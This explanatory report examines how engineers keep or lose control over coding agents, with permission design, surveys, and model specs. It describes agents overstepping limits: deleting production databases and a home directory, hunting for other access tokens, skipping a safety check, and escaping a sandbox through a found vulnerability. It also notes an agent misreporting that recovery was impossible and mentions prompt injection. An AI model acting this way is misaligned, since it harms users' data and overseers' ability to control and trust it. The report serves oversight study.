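# Human control over agentic coding tools: how engineers lose it and how permission and interface design can restore it

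## What a coding agent does and what it means to control one

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that carries out programming tasks in many steps, with little or no human input between them. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in GitHub Copilot are among the best known. An engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's source files, runs commands and tests its own work. The engineer is usually still responsible for the result, including edits and commands that nobody reviewed. How much control the engineer keeps depends on how the tool works, particularly on when a person can see what the agent is doing and intervene.

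### The agent loop

Suppose a web application has a test that logs in with a valid password and expects to reach the user's home page. The test fails after yesterday's changes, and an engineer types "fix the failing login test".

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a file or run a program. The software around it does that. This software sends the model the engineer's instruction with a list of the available tools, and the model answers with a tool call: one action for the software to carry out, such as editing a file, running a shell command or fetching a web page. The job might then go like this:

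1. The model outputs a tool call to run the login test. The software runs it and returns the result: the test expected the home page and got "session expired".
2. The model calls for the test file, then for the file that creates login sessions. The software returns the text of both.
3. The second file sets the expiry time by the local clock and checks it against universal time, so on a server in New York every new session has expired before it begins. The model proposes a one-line edit, and the software writes it to disk.
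4. The model calls for the whole set of tests. The login test passes, but a test of the "remember me" box now fails. The model reads that code, proposes a second edit and runs everything again.
5. All tests pass. The model's next output holds no tool call, only a message that the bug is fixed, and the software hands the session back to the engineer.

Each result is added to the text from which the model produces its next step, so nobody wrote this sequence in advance. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these tools, describes the same cycle, which runs until the agent gets stuck or reaches a "loosely defined 'done' state". That phrase is accurate, because the model's own output ends the loop and its evidence is a passing test. The test would pass whether the model had repaired the clock bug, made every session last a year, or rewritten the test to expect "session expired". In Willison's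 account, a skilled person then reviews the work and almost always finds it unsatisfactory. Models have improved a good deal since he wrote that in June 2025, but the review he describes still comes after the loop has ended.

Tool makers have put most of their controls at the step between the model's proposal and its execution. A permission prompt stops the agent there until the user approves or rejects a single tool call. The permission mode is a setting that determines which tool calls need approval, and from whom or what. One mode might let the agent read files freely but make it ask before running commands, while bypass mode lets it run every tool call without asking. A sandbox restricts execution itself, using the operating system or a virtual machine to limit which files and networks the agent can reach, whatever the model proposes.

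Other features help the engineer inspect the result. A diff shows the lines a change adds and removes, which would be a handful for the login bug fix. A pull request submits a set of changes for review before they join the shared codebase.

### What autocomplete left to the programmer

Coding assistants before agents mostly completed text. As the programmer typed, the tool suggested the rest of the line or the next few lines, and the programmer pressed a key to accept them. To fix the login bug this way, the programmer would have had to run the test, work out the cause, open the session file and put the cursor on the faulty line before the tool could suggest a fix. Programmers could accept a bad suggestion without thinking, but the tool changed nothing until they accepted it, and it ran no commands.

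DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, distinguishes "predictive text" from "agent mode" when it asks developers how they use AI. Its *Survey Questions* describe agent mode as AI working in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight". They also list chat and broad, coordinated code changes as separate modes.

In the login example, the engineer made one decision, to have the test fixed. The agent decided which files were relevant, what the cause was, which of several repairs to make, whether the test itself could be changed, which commands to run and when the evidence was good enough. It also chose what to tell the engineer at the end. On a larger job, the agent makes more decisions. Osmani (2026) notes in *The future of agentic coding* that an agent may carry out dozens of steps before it needs human feedback, and that agents now also handle the bookkeeping.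 An engineer can assign a reported bug to GitHub's agent, which starts a temporary environment, creates a branch (a separate line of changes), runs the tests and opens a pull request. Google's agent Jules first presents a plan for approval.

Osmani observes that people who work like this put most of their effort into describing the task at the start and reviewing the result at the end. They do little in between, so one engineer can run several agents at once. Osmani presents this as a trade of fine-grained control for throughput, and on the whole favours it. But the agent does more than write code between those two points. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. A reviewer could read every line of the login fix and never learn that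 the agent had also emptied a database table to get the test to run. Wu and colleagues therefore treat code review and the approval of actions as two separate checks.

### How many engineers work this way

Programmers' use of AI agents has grown, judging by two surveys from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In its 2025 annual survey, which drew over 49,000 responses, 31% of respondents used agents and 14% used them daily. In a smaller follow-up of 1,100 respondents in late April 2026, 59% used agents and 37% used them daily, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

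The comparison is rough. The question covered agents used at work for "development or otherwise", so some of the 59% may never have used an agent for coding. The share who used no AI technology also rose between the two surveys, from 14% to 21%. That is odd in a year of rapid adoption and suggests that the smaller survey reached a different mix of people.

The newest annual survey doesn't extend the trend line either. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports 66% for "coding agents", but that category also covers coding assistants, and so includes people who only use autocomplete. Of those users, 73% use the tools daily. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that in every year of the series, Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own site, blog and email list, so its respondents are volunteers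 and not a random sample.

*AI Coding Agents* (2026), a report by the programming software company JetBrains, gives a much higher figure: 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. In Stack Overflow's April survey, half of respondents used agents at least weekly. Three months of growth is unlikely to explain the whole gap. JetBrains counted over 15,000 people, all with jobs that involve programming, whereas Stack Overflow's respondents included students and executives. JetBrains also set regional quotas and reweighted its sample for familiarity with its own products, among other things, which should make it more representative. But the sample still wasn't random, and JetBrains sells coding agents. It seems safe to say that most professional programmers used an agent every week by mid-2026, but it is unclear whether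 the share was six in ten or nine in ten.

In the same survey, which JetBrains discusses in *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), it also asked developers what percentage of their code agents had written. According to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*, respondents said that, on average, agents had fully generated 47% of their work code in the previous month, while they had written 38% themselves with AI help and 27% without it. (The shares add up to more than 100% because JetBrains calculated the averages from the midpoints of answer bands.) About 22% of developers left more than four fifths of their code to agents. This share was higher among those with six or more years of experience (25%) than among those with one or two years (18%). Respondents estimated these figures from memory, and nobody checked them against the code.

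People who use agents this much still report keeping some control over them. In Stack Overflow's April survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked them from making system changes without approval. Trust also depends on being able to check the output. In the annual survey, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while 6.6% trusted it for important work decisions. These self-reports are weak evidence of what respondents do when an approval prompt appears, since people often approve without reading.

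### Four abilities

An engineer controls a coding agent to the extent that they can set the task and its limits, know what the agent is doing, stop or correct it in time, and undo or take over its work.

*Setting the task and its limits* includes enforcing the limits as well as writing them down. The engineer can add "don't change the test file" to the login request, and the model may well comply. If the operating system also blocks the agent from writing to that file, the limit holds even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. Enforcement is important because agents sometimes go beyond the task they were given.

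*Knowing what the agent is doing* requires information in a form that a busy person can use. A complete record of 200 tool calls includes the agent's rewrite of the session code, but an engineer with no realistic chance of finding it there doesn't know about the change.

The time available for *stopping or correcting* depends on the action. An engineer can correct a wrong edit in their own copy of the code hours later, but stopping a command that deletes customer records is only useful before the software runs it.

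*Undoing or taking over* covers two different actions. Version control, which stores earlier states of the code, can restore the session file in seconds, but it cannot recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Taking over means finishing or repairing the job by hand, which requires the engineer to understand the code as the agent left it.

These abilities depend on one another. An engineer who doesn't know that something is going wrong has no reason to stop it. A strong ability can also make up for a weak one. If the agent works on a disposable copy and everything it does there is reversible, an engineer who notices a mistake an hour late loses little more than that hour. Control in this sense comes in degrees, and fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less control.

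Users seem to want much the same things. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and asked what would make them grant more autonomy. Developers wanted reliability, but in more than half of the responses, they also asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. The researchers used a convenience sample, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the recruitment service Prolific, and excluded 380 of 583 submissions as careless, duplicate or suspicious. The survey therefore shows what some users want, but not how common those wishes are among developers in general.

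### Presence, responsibility and meaningful human control

Discussions of oversight often focus on where the person stands in the process. Stack Overflow's *Human input needed* (2026), which invited developers to its April survey, asked whether they were still "human-in-the-loop" or had moved to "human-on-the-loop", overseeing a bot that does the work. Neither position determines how much control a person has. An engineer who approves forty shell commands in an afternoon but understands only five is present at every step and controls very little. A colleague sets the agent to work in a sandbox with no passwords or network access, goes to a meeting, and returns to a short diff that she can read and, if necessary, discard. She has kept most of the four abilities even though she was away while the agent worked.

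Responsibility is separate from control. The engineer who merges the login fix (adds it to the shared codebase) will normally have to answer for it to colleagues and an employer, and the firm may have to answer to its customers. These duties come from a role or a contract, so they stay the same even if the diff was too long to read or the agent ran a command while the engineer was looking elsewhere. An engineer can therefore be fully responsible for work they had almost no control over, and a rule that "a human must approve every change" may only determine who takes the blame.

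Philosophers have tried to define what must connect a person to a machine's behaviour for that person to control it. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains that it is meant to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The engineer wants the login test to pass because customers should be able to get in and strangers should not. An agent that corrects the clock error responds to that reason, but one that rewrites the test to expect failure satisfies only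 the wording of the request. The relevant facts might include whether the database that the test writes to also serves real customers. Under the *tracing* condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. For the login fix, that chain runs from the engineer who gave the task and merged the change to the people at the vendor who built the agent and chose its default permissions. Version control records who merged what, so it is easy to identify someone in the chain, but this achieves little if that person had no practical way of learning that the agent had made every session last a year.

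## How agents go beyond the task they were given

An engineer who asks an agent to "fix the failing login test" leaves most of the task's limits unstated. The engineer would let the agent read the session code but not empty a customer table, without specifying either in the request. The agent has to infer these limits, and may infer different ones from those the engineer intended. It can also break a limit that the engineer did write down, or delete the wrong thing by mistake.

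### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. In auto mode, a second model decides in the user's place whether a tool call may run, and these are the cases it has to catch.

*Overreach* is an action that serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic calls it overeager behaviour. In the login example, the agent might lack access to the test database and use an administrator's password it came across in a configuration file.

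In an *honest mistake*, the agent is wrong about what its action affects. For example, it resets a database that three colleagues are using because it assumed the database was a private test copy. The engineer would not have objected if that assumption had been correct.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to divert the agent from the user's task by planting instructions in content the agent reads. For example, a comment in a downloaded library might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address.

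A *misaligned model* pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic writes that it evaluates every model it releases for this and doesn't currently see it in practice.

Refusing to run the command works against all four. A clearer request helps mainly with overreach, because it can't correct an agent that has mistaken one database for another.

Overreach is hard to spot because the action does help with the task. If an injected instruction makes an agent working on a login test send passwords to a stranger's server, a reviewer can see that the action has nothing to do with the test. To recognize overreach, the reviewer has to know whether the user allowed the action. That depends on what the user typed earlier, or on what the user had in mind but never typed, so the reviewer can't tell from the command alone.

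Anthropic's automated approver sometimes treats a user's request as permission for actions the user never authorised. In a test on 52 overeager actions from employees' real sessions, it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it identified that a command would overwrite the code's shared history, but treated the instruction "clean up the PR" as permission to run it. The sample is small, but if a model built to judge authorisation makes this mistake, a busy engineer glancing at a command probably makes it too.

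### Three requests and where the agent left them

The post includes several entries that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. Anthropic says the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report that accompanied the model, documents the same pattern. The company selected the entries to explain its own product and gives no transcripts. But they do show where the agent's actions departed from the request, which press reports of bigger accidents rarely do.

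In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches can exist on the engineer's own machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the ones it wanted, and issued a command to delete them. It had inferred that the request extended to the server and that its pattern matched what the user meant by "old". The first inference caused the problem, because the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic classifies the action as destructive and irreversible, and considers the request too vague to authorise it.

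A user who asked an agent to "cancel my job" had authorised it to cancel one program, their own, on a shared computing cluster, but hadn't named the job. The agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A similar name is poor evidence of ownership, and the job might have belonged to someone else. Still, a near match would usually be right, and filling in missing details is a large part of what makes an agent useful. The agent took a decision that the user hadn't delegated. If the job was someone else's, it also made an honest mistake, so the two categories can overlap.

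In the third case, the agent hit a login error partway through a task. The user had authorised it to do the task with the access it already had. The agent inferred that the error was another obstacle to get past, and it searched environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. It went beyond the request when it began that search, before using any token it found, because someone may have issued those tokens for a different purpose. Each step of such a search is ordinary. Agents routinely read configuration files, and Claude Code doesn't ask for approval to read a file.

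In a related entry, a safety check failed during a deployment, the step that puts new code into service, and the agent reran the command with an option that skips the check. A refused login and a failed safety check are both signs that somebody has set a limit. But the model receives them in the same form as a failing test, as text from a tool reporting that something didn't work. An agent that is good at getting past failing tests will tend to treat a refusal the same way unless something distinguishes the two.

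### The Replit database

The best-known public case is from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an agent writes and runs the software users describe. On the ninth day, he found the live database gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the database "without permission during a code and action freeze".

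Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes without his approval, but this freeze existed only as text in the conversation, because Replit offered no way to enforce it. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* identifies the biggest problem as the agent's access to the production database, which held live data, during development work. Lemkin had assumed that test and live data were in separate databases, but there was only one. After some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles from it.

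Lemkin got the data back, although the agent had told him that this was impossible and he had believed it for a while. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July saying that Replit's rollback function had worked after all, whereas Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and production databases. Fortune reports that he also promised a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without the agent making any.

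Some details of the story are less certain than the headlines suggest. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It questioned calling a project a few days old "production", and noted that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback function. The published record also doesn't support the common claim that the agent deleted the database after eleven warnings not to. Lemkin had certainly told the agent to change nothing, but SaaStr connects the eleven warnings with unauthorised code changes during the freeze. In The Register's report, he mentions them while complaining about other errors, including 4,000 invented people in a database.

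It is also unclear why the agent did it. It wrote that it had "panicked", and many reports repeated this as an explanation. According to the Japanese IT site @IT, the agent judged recreating the tables to be the cleanest fix. That would be clear overreach, whereas it would have been an honest mistake if the agent had taken the empty results to mean the database was empty. The agent's explanation is weak evidence either way, because a model asked to explain its behaviour afterwards produces a plausible account that may not be true, and this one was also wrong about the rollback.

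The agent broke the code freeze again on 20 July. By Lemkin's account, this happened seconds after he posted that nobody could enforce a freeze on such platforms. SaaStr doubted that the planning-only mode would solve this. Separate databases protect the data whatever the agent does, but they don't make the agent obey a code freeze.

### The AWS outage and Kiro

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, went down for 13 hours in one region. The Financial Times later reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let the agent make changes without oversight, and it chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. The account came from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's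 *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and AWS has never released its internal report on the cause.

The instruction is known only in outline. One of the newspaper's sources said the engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", and @IT describes the issue as a minor bug. Staff treated the tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to passages from the newspaper's report copied to a forum under the title *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The engineers also made their changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

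Amazon rejected the story and attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It also said the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had broader permissions than expected.

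The two sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that another event affected AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon said in its earlier statement that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. These statements are compatible if that incident happened outside AWS, but Amazon doesn't explicitly say in its reply that it did.

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than their tone suggests. The access settings explain how a destructive action could go through, but not why an agent with an issue to resolve chose to delete the environment. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done it, and its main remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, applies to people and agents alike. Whether Kiro overreached depends on the wording of its instructions, which nobody has published. An engineer who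 wrote "fix this bug" would not have authorised a rebuild, but one who wrote "get the service into a clean state by whatever means" arguably would have.

### A deleted home directory

The third incident involved a far smaller task. On 8 December 2025 a Reddit user posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and the agent had run this command:

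`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first part of the command deletes folders and everything in them without asking for confirmation. The next three items are project folders, which the user may well have wanted deleted. The last item, `~/`, is the user's home directory, which contains the desktop, the documents and the store of saved passwords. The agent was running with the user's own permissions, so the operating system had no basis for blocking the command.

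The diagnosis comes from Claude, which read the user's log afterwards, and Willison quoted it the next day. The user's post doesn't mention the permission mode, so it is unclear whether a prompt appeared and the user approved it. How much the user lost is also uncertain. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* states that recovery was impossible because of the way modern Macs clear deleted data, but the user was still asking whether the damage was reversible. Docker sells sandboxes for coding agents, so it benefits if the incident looks severe. The user prompt that Docker prints is an illustration, not a quotation.

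This was more likely an error in composing the command than overreach, because deleting a home directory does nothing for an old repository and no reading of the request calls for it. Another case that Docker describes suggests how such an error might arise. According to a bug report from November 2025, Claude Code had created a folder literally named `~`. When it later tried to remove that folder, the shell, the program that interprets typed commands, expanded the symbol to the home directory and deleted that instead. In October, the developer Mike Wolak had reported a deletion that started at the root of his file system and removed every file he owned. Docker says he was not using bypass mode, but the permission system failed to detect what the command would expand to.

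Newer models still make such mistakes. The CyberSec Guru, a minor security site, reports that in 2026 Claude Code, running the model Fable 5, was asked to clear an application's cache but wiped data because of misplaced quotation marks.

### Why a written rule can fail

Lemkin's freeze was a clear rule, but the agent broke it. The model generates its next step from all the text in its context, including the written rule, the task and everything the tools have returned. Other text can outweigh the rule unless something outside the model also enforces it.

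An agent's rules compete mainly with its task, which usually has a visible measure of success, such as a passing test. Each error message also gives the agent a new reason to continue. Following a rule produces no such signal. Docker describes a case outside programming in which Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, which he recovered from an online backup.

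A rule can also break down gradually. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) describes how this happened while Weber was building an exam-grading application at the University of St.Gallen with a coding agent, without writing any code by hand. On the fifth day she introduced a checkpoint, which the tools did not enforce. The agent was to put each change on a separate branch and submit it as a pull request, to be merged into the main code only after automatic tests and her own check of the running program.

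The agent bypassed the new checkpoint the same day. Weber had proposed moving the scoring rules into their own module, but the agent advised against it as over-engineering, and she gave way. That afternoon the application gained a second grading method, and about fifteen screens, each with its own copy of the rules, began to show wrong or empty results. While repairing them, the agent proposed, edited and committed changes (saved them to the project's history) over many steps in a single turn, without stopping at the checkpoint. Of the 39 code commits that day, five had the required written specification. Eight revisions of the user interface had no test.

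Weber and colleagues call the mechanism an "oversight inversion". Autocomplete guarantees that the developer sees every change, but an agent that commits its own work removes that guarantee, so someone has to enforce oversight. The breach is also hard to notice while it is happening, because each step, such as directly committing a quick repair to a broken screen, seems a reasonable exception. The pattern was clear in the commit record afterwards, when it was too late to intervene.

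On the sixth day Weber installed a guard that prevented the agent from writing to the main branch. Of the next 27 code changes, 26 included a test and 22 included a specification. The comparison favours enforced limits, but it is one developer's account of her own project, and Weber and colleagues call it anecdotal. The agent had ignored the rule only hours after it was introduced, during an unusual afternoon of emergency repairs, so compliance might have improved without the guard. The team also didn't systematically keep the transcripts, which makes it hard to check how the rule was worded in the agent's instructions. Five of the 27 changes still lacked a specification, which was required but not enforced by the guard.

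### Agents that run for hours

The longer an agent works, the more chances it has to leave its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) makes this point about a model the company trained for long-running work. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, training the model further, adding monitoring of whole runs, and giving users more visibility and control.

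*OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the details of one failure, which involved a public project for training a small language model. The user had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the agent followed the project's own instructions, which asked contributors to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the agent spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and opened the pull request in public.

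Text in the project's files displaced the user's instruction, much as a prompt injection would, although no attacker had planted it. The user's "only" and the blocked connection both marked the limit, but the agent treated the blocked connection as a technical problem, like the agent that hunted for tokens after a login error. Earlier models stayed within the limit on this task because they failed to find a way out and gave up on the pull request, so their good record is no evidence that they respected it. A stronger model can succeed where they failed, so reassuring results from older models call for caution. thezvi concludes that OpenAI has accepted that its models will try to get around their sandboxes.

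Agents may go beyond their task partly because they forget instructions. OpenAI reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, according to a passage of the post quoted by generichousewife b, a user of the forum LessWrong. OpenAI says that training for this capability produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts", but, as the same user points out, it doesn't explain what the training involved. Better memory would fix only the forgetting. It wouldn't stop an agent that remembers "only to Slack" from deciding that the project's instructions take precedence.

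### How often it happens

Incidents show that agents overreach, but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's 52 cases have the same limitation because they come from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The company says the set is small because each case requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in real work.

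The closest figure to a rate comes from Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, as reported by @IT. Anthropic graded harmful actions that users had not asked for on a severity scale, where level 7 means deleting rows from a production database. The share at level 7 or above was 6.3% when users approved actions by hand and 2.4% in auto mode, where an automated approver decides.

These figures are hard to interpret because @IT doesn't specify what they are percentages of. The 6.3% would be alarming if it covered all sessions, but much less so if it covered only sessions that touched a production system. The figures also appear to count honest mistakes together with overreach. Users chose their own mode, and engineers who work on live systems may be more inclined to keep manual approval on, which alone could produce a gap between the two groups.

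## When an agent should stop and ask

A single question would have prevented some of the trouble in these incidents. The agent that deleted branches on a shared server could have asked whether "old branches" meant only the local copies, and the agent that tried to cancel a stranger's job could have asked for the job's name. But agents also make many small assumptions that turn out to be right, and an engineer who had to confirm each one would gain little from using an agent.

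### Weighing a question against a mistake

Asking interrupts the developer, whereas continuing on a wrong assumption can create work to fix later, as Wu and colleagues put it. Written as a rule, an agent should ask when

*p* × *R* > *I*

where *p* is the probability that its assumption is wrong, *R* is the cost of repairing the result, and *I* is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose the agent repairing the login test has to choose how long a session should last. In this invented example, its guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, a wrong guess would take 30 minutes to rework, and the engineer would need 3 minutes to answer a question. Guessing would lead to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of rework on average, twice the time needed to answer the question, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is a 10% chance of error. At 5%, guessing would lead to only 1.5 minutes of rework on average, so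 the agent should carry on.

Now suppose the agent wants to empty a database table that it takes for test data. If the table holds live customer records and there is no backup, no amount of rework will bring them back. Say the company would put the loss at 500 hours of work, or 30,000 minutes. The break-even point falls to 3 ÷ 30,000, or one in ten thousand, so the agent could skip the question only if it were more than 99.99% sure. Nothing in the incidents so far suggests that agents judge their own assumptions that well. For a step like this, the sensible policy is always to ask. (Irreversibility alone doesn't make a step costly, though. Nobody can recall a routine email to a colleague, but a mistaken one usually costs no more than an apology.)

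An agent can also read the project's documentation to make a wrong guess less likely, back up the table before changing it so that a mistake can be undone, or ask all its questions at the start, while the engineer is still thinking about the task. A question in the middle of a long run may delay the work by far more than three minutes if the engineer is in a meeting and the agent sits idle until she returns.

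The rule leaves out two difficulties. The first is that the agent has to estimate *p* itself. If the true chance of error is 20% but the agent puts it at 2%, the expected loss from guessing appears to be only 0.6 minutes, and the agent doesn't ask. Honest mistakes are the worst case, because an agent that confuses one database with another may have no doubt at all. Models can also be overconfident about what the user has consented to, as Anthropic's automated approver sometimes was. The second difficulty is that the decision recurs. *Drift-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents cope with faulty user input, describes the choice between acting and asking as one that agents face at each step, so an agent that makes 200 tool calls has to choose correctly 200 times.

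The other difficulty is that the user has to think about the answer. An engineer who looks at the session code needs three minutes to answer. One who presses "yes" after two seconds is barely interrupted, but that answer corrects very little, and the log will still record that a person agreed. Needless questions probably make this worse, because people learn from them that the agent's suggestion is usually fine.

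### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents to its Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an agent should act within a scope of permitted actions, subgoals and costs that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to. It should also control and communicate side effects by preferring reversible approaches, and by minimising and disclosing irreversible actions.

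The following month's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, it says the model should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, ask clarifying questions "as appropriate", and take extra care with tool calls that are hard to reverse. These are the same considerations as *p* and *R*, but "as appropriate" leaves the threshold for asking to the model.

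OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should exercise good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, clarifies what counts as authorisation, and makes controlling side effects a user-level principle. In the 2025 version, users and developers could override principles at that level, but only explicitly. If that still holds, an engineer can tell an agent to delete files without checking first, but the agent shouldn't infer this permission from the engineer's impatience.

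In one of several new examples about scope, the model should agree on limits with the user before booking a business trip to London, in this case a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. It must stay within both even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. In another example, a user wants the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The coding agent that met a login error and went looking for other people's access tokens was in much the same position, and should have reported the error.

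OpenAI doesn't want agents to ask about everything. *Our approach to the model spec* says that in agentic work the model should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". Instead of asking or guessing silently, an agent can also act on an assumption and disclose it. According to Infobae, a model comparing job offers may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. A coding agent could likewise report that it had set sessions to expire after 30 minutes and point to the line to change. This takes the engineer a few seconds and works well for reversible choices if she reads the message, but it doesn't help if the agent has deleted a table.

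Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a "constitution" of principles for its Claude models. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and recommends that other developers do the same with their models. The company regards this training as an addition to permission systems and human oversight, which seems right, since training makes a model more likely to ask but can't guarantee that it will.

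OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The principle of an agreed scope was about ten months old when OpenAI described the agent that broke out of its sandbox to open a public pull request. Under the Spec's 2025 text, instructions found in files or tool outputs have no authority unless the user or another higher-ranking source grants it, so the user's instruction "only to Slack" should have overridden the project's contributor guide.

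The Spec may also be least useful in difficult cases, where agents most need it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and fail to show what the model should do in such cases. The London trip example is open to this objection because anyone can tell when a booking costs more than $4,000, whereas an instruction like "Clean up old branches" sets no numerical limit.

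### Five roles for the user

How often an agent should ask also depends on what part the engineer wants to play. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish five levels of agent autonomy by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Applied to the login fix, the roles might divide the work like this:

| Role | What the engineer does | What the agent asks |
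|---|---|---|
| Operator | Decides each step, and tells the agent which test to run and which line to change | What to do next |
| Collaborator | Plans with the agent and does part of the work, perhaps writing the fix while the agent writes a new test | Anything that affects the shared plan |
| Consultant | Supplies knowledge and preferences while the agent leads | How long a session should last |
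| Approver | Accepts or rejects the steps that the agent considers risky | Whether it may reset the database |
| Observer | Watches, and stops the agent if necessary | Nothing |

An engineer loses a good deal of control in going from consultant to approver. The agent asks a consultant how long sessions should last, but it might never ask an approver, because making every session last a year doesn't look dangerous the way resetting a database does. The agent also asks an approver for permission instead of missing facts, and an engineer can give permission without thinking, whereas supplying a fact takes at least some thought.

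The roles are harder to apply than the table suggests. When Wu and colleagues piloted their survey with the five levels, participants found them difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. An engineer may well be a consultant on the design, an approver of one command and an observer of the tests within ten minutes. In the final survey, the autonomy granted varied much more between developers than between activities. With a single vendor default, an agent will therefore ask some engineers too often and others too rarely.

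### What Claude Code users do as they gain experience

More experienced Claude Code users let Claude run without manual approval more often, but they also interrupt it more often, according to Anthropic's February 2026 study of interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

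Claude often stopped by itself. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and it asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), and requesting missing credentials or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were for approval before an action, so Claude mostly stopped to get the user's input rather than permission.

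Asking more questions on complex tasks fits the rule, because wrong assumptions are more likely there. But Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan first, may affect the count. The figures also don't show whether Claude asks more when a mistake would be serious, and for irreversible actions the seriousness of a mistake matters more than the complexity of the task.

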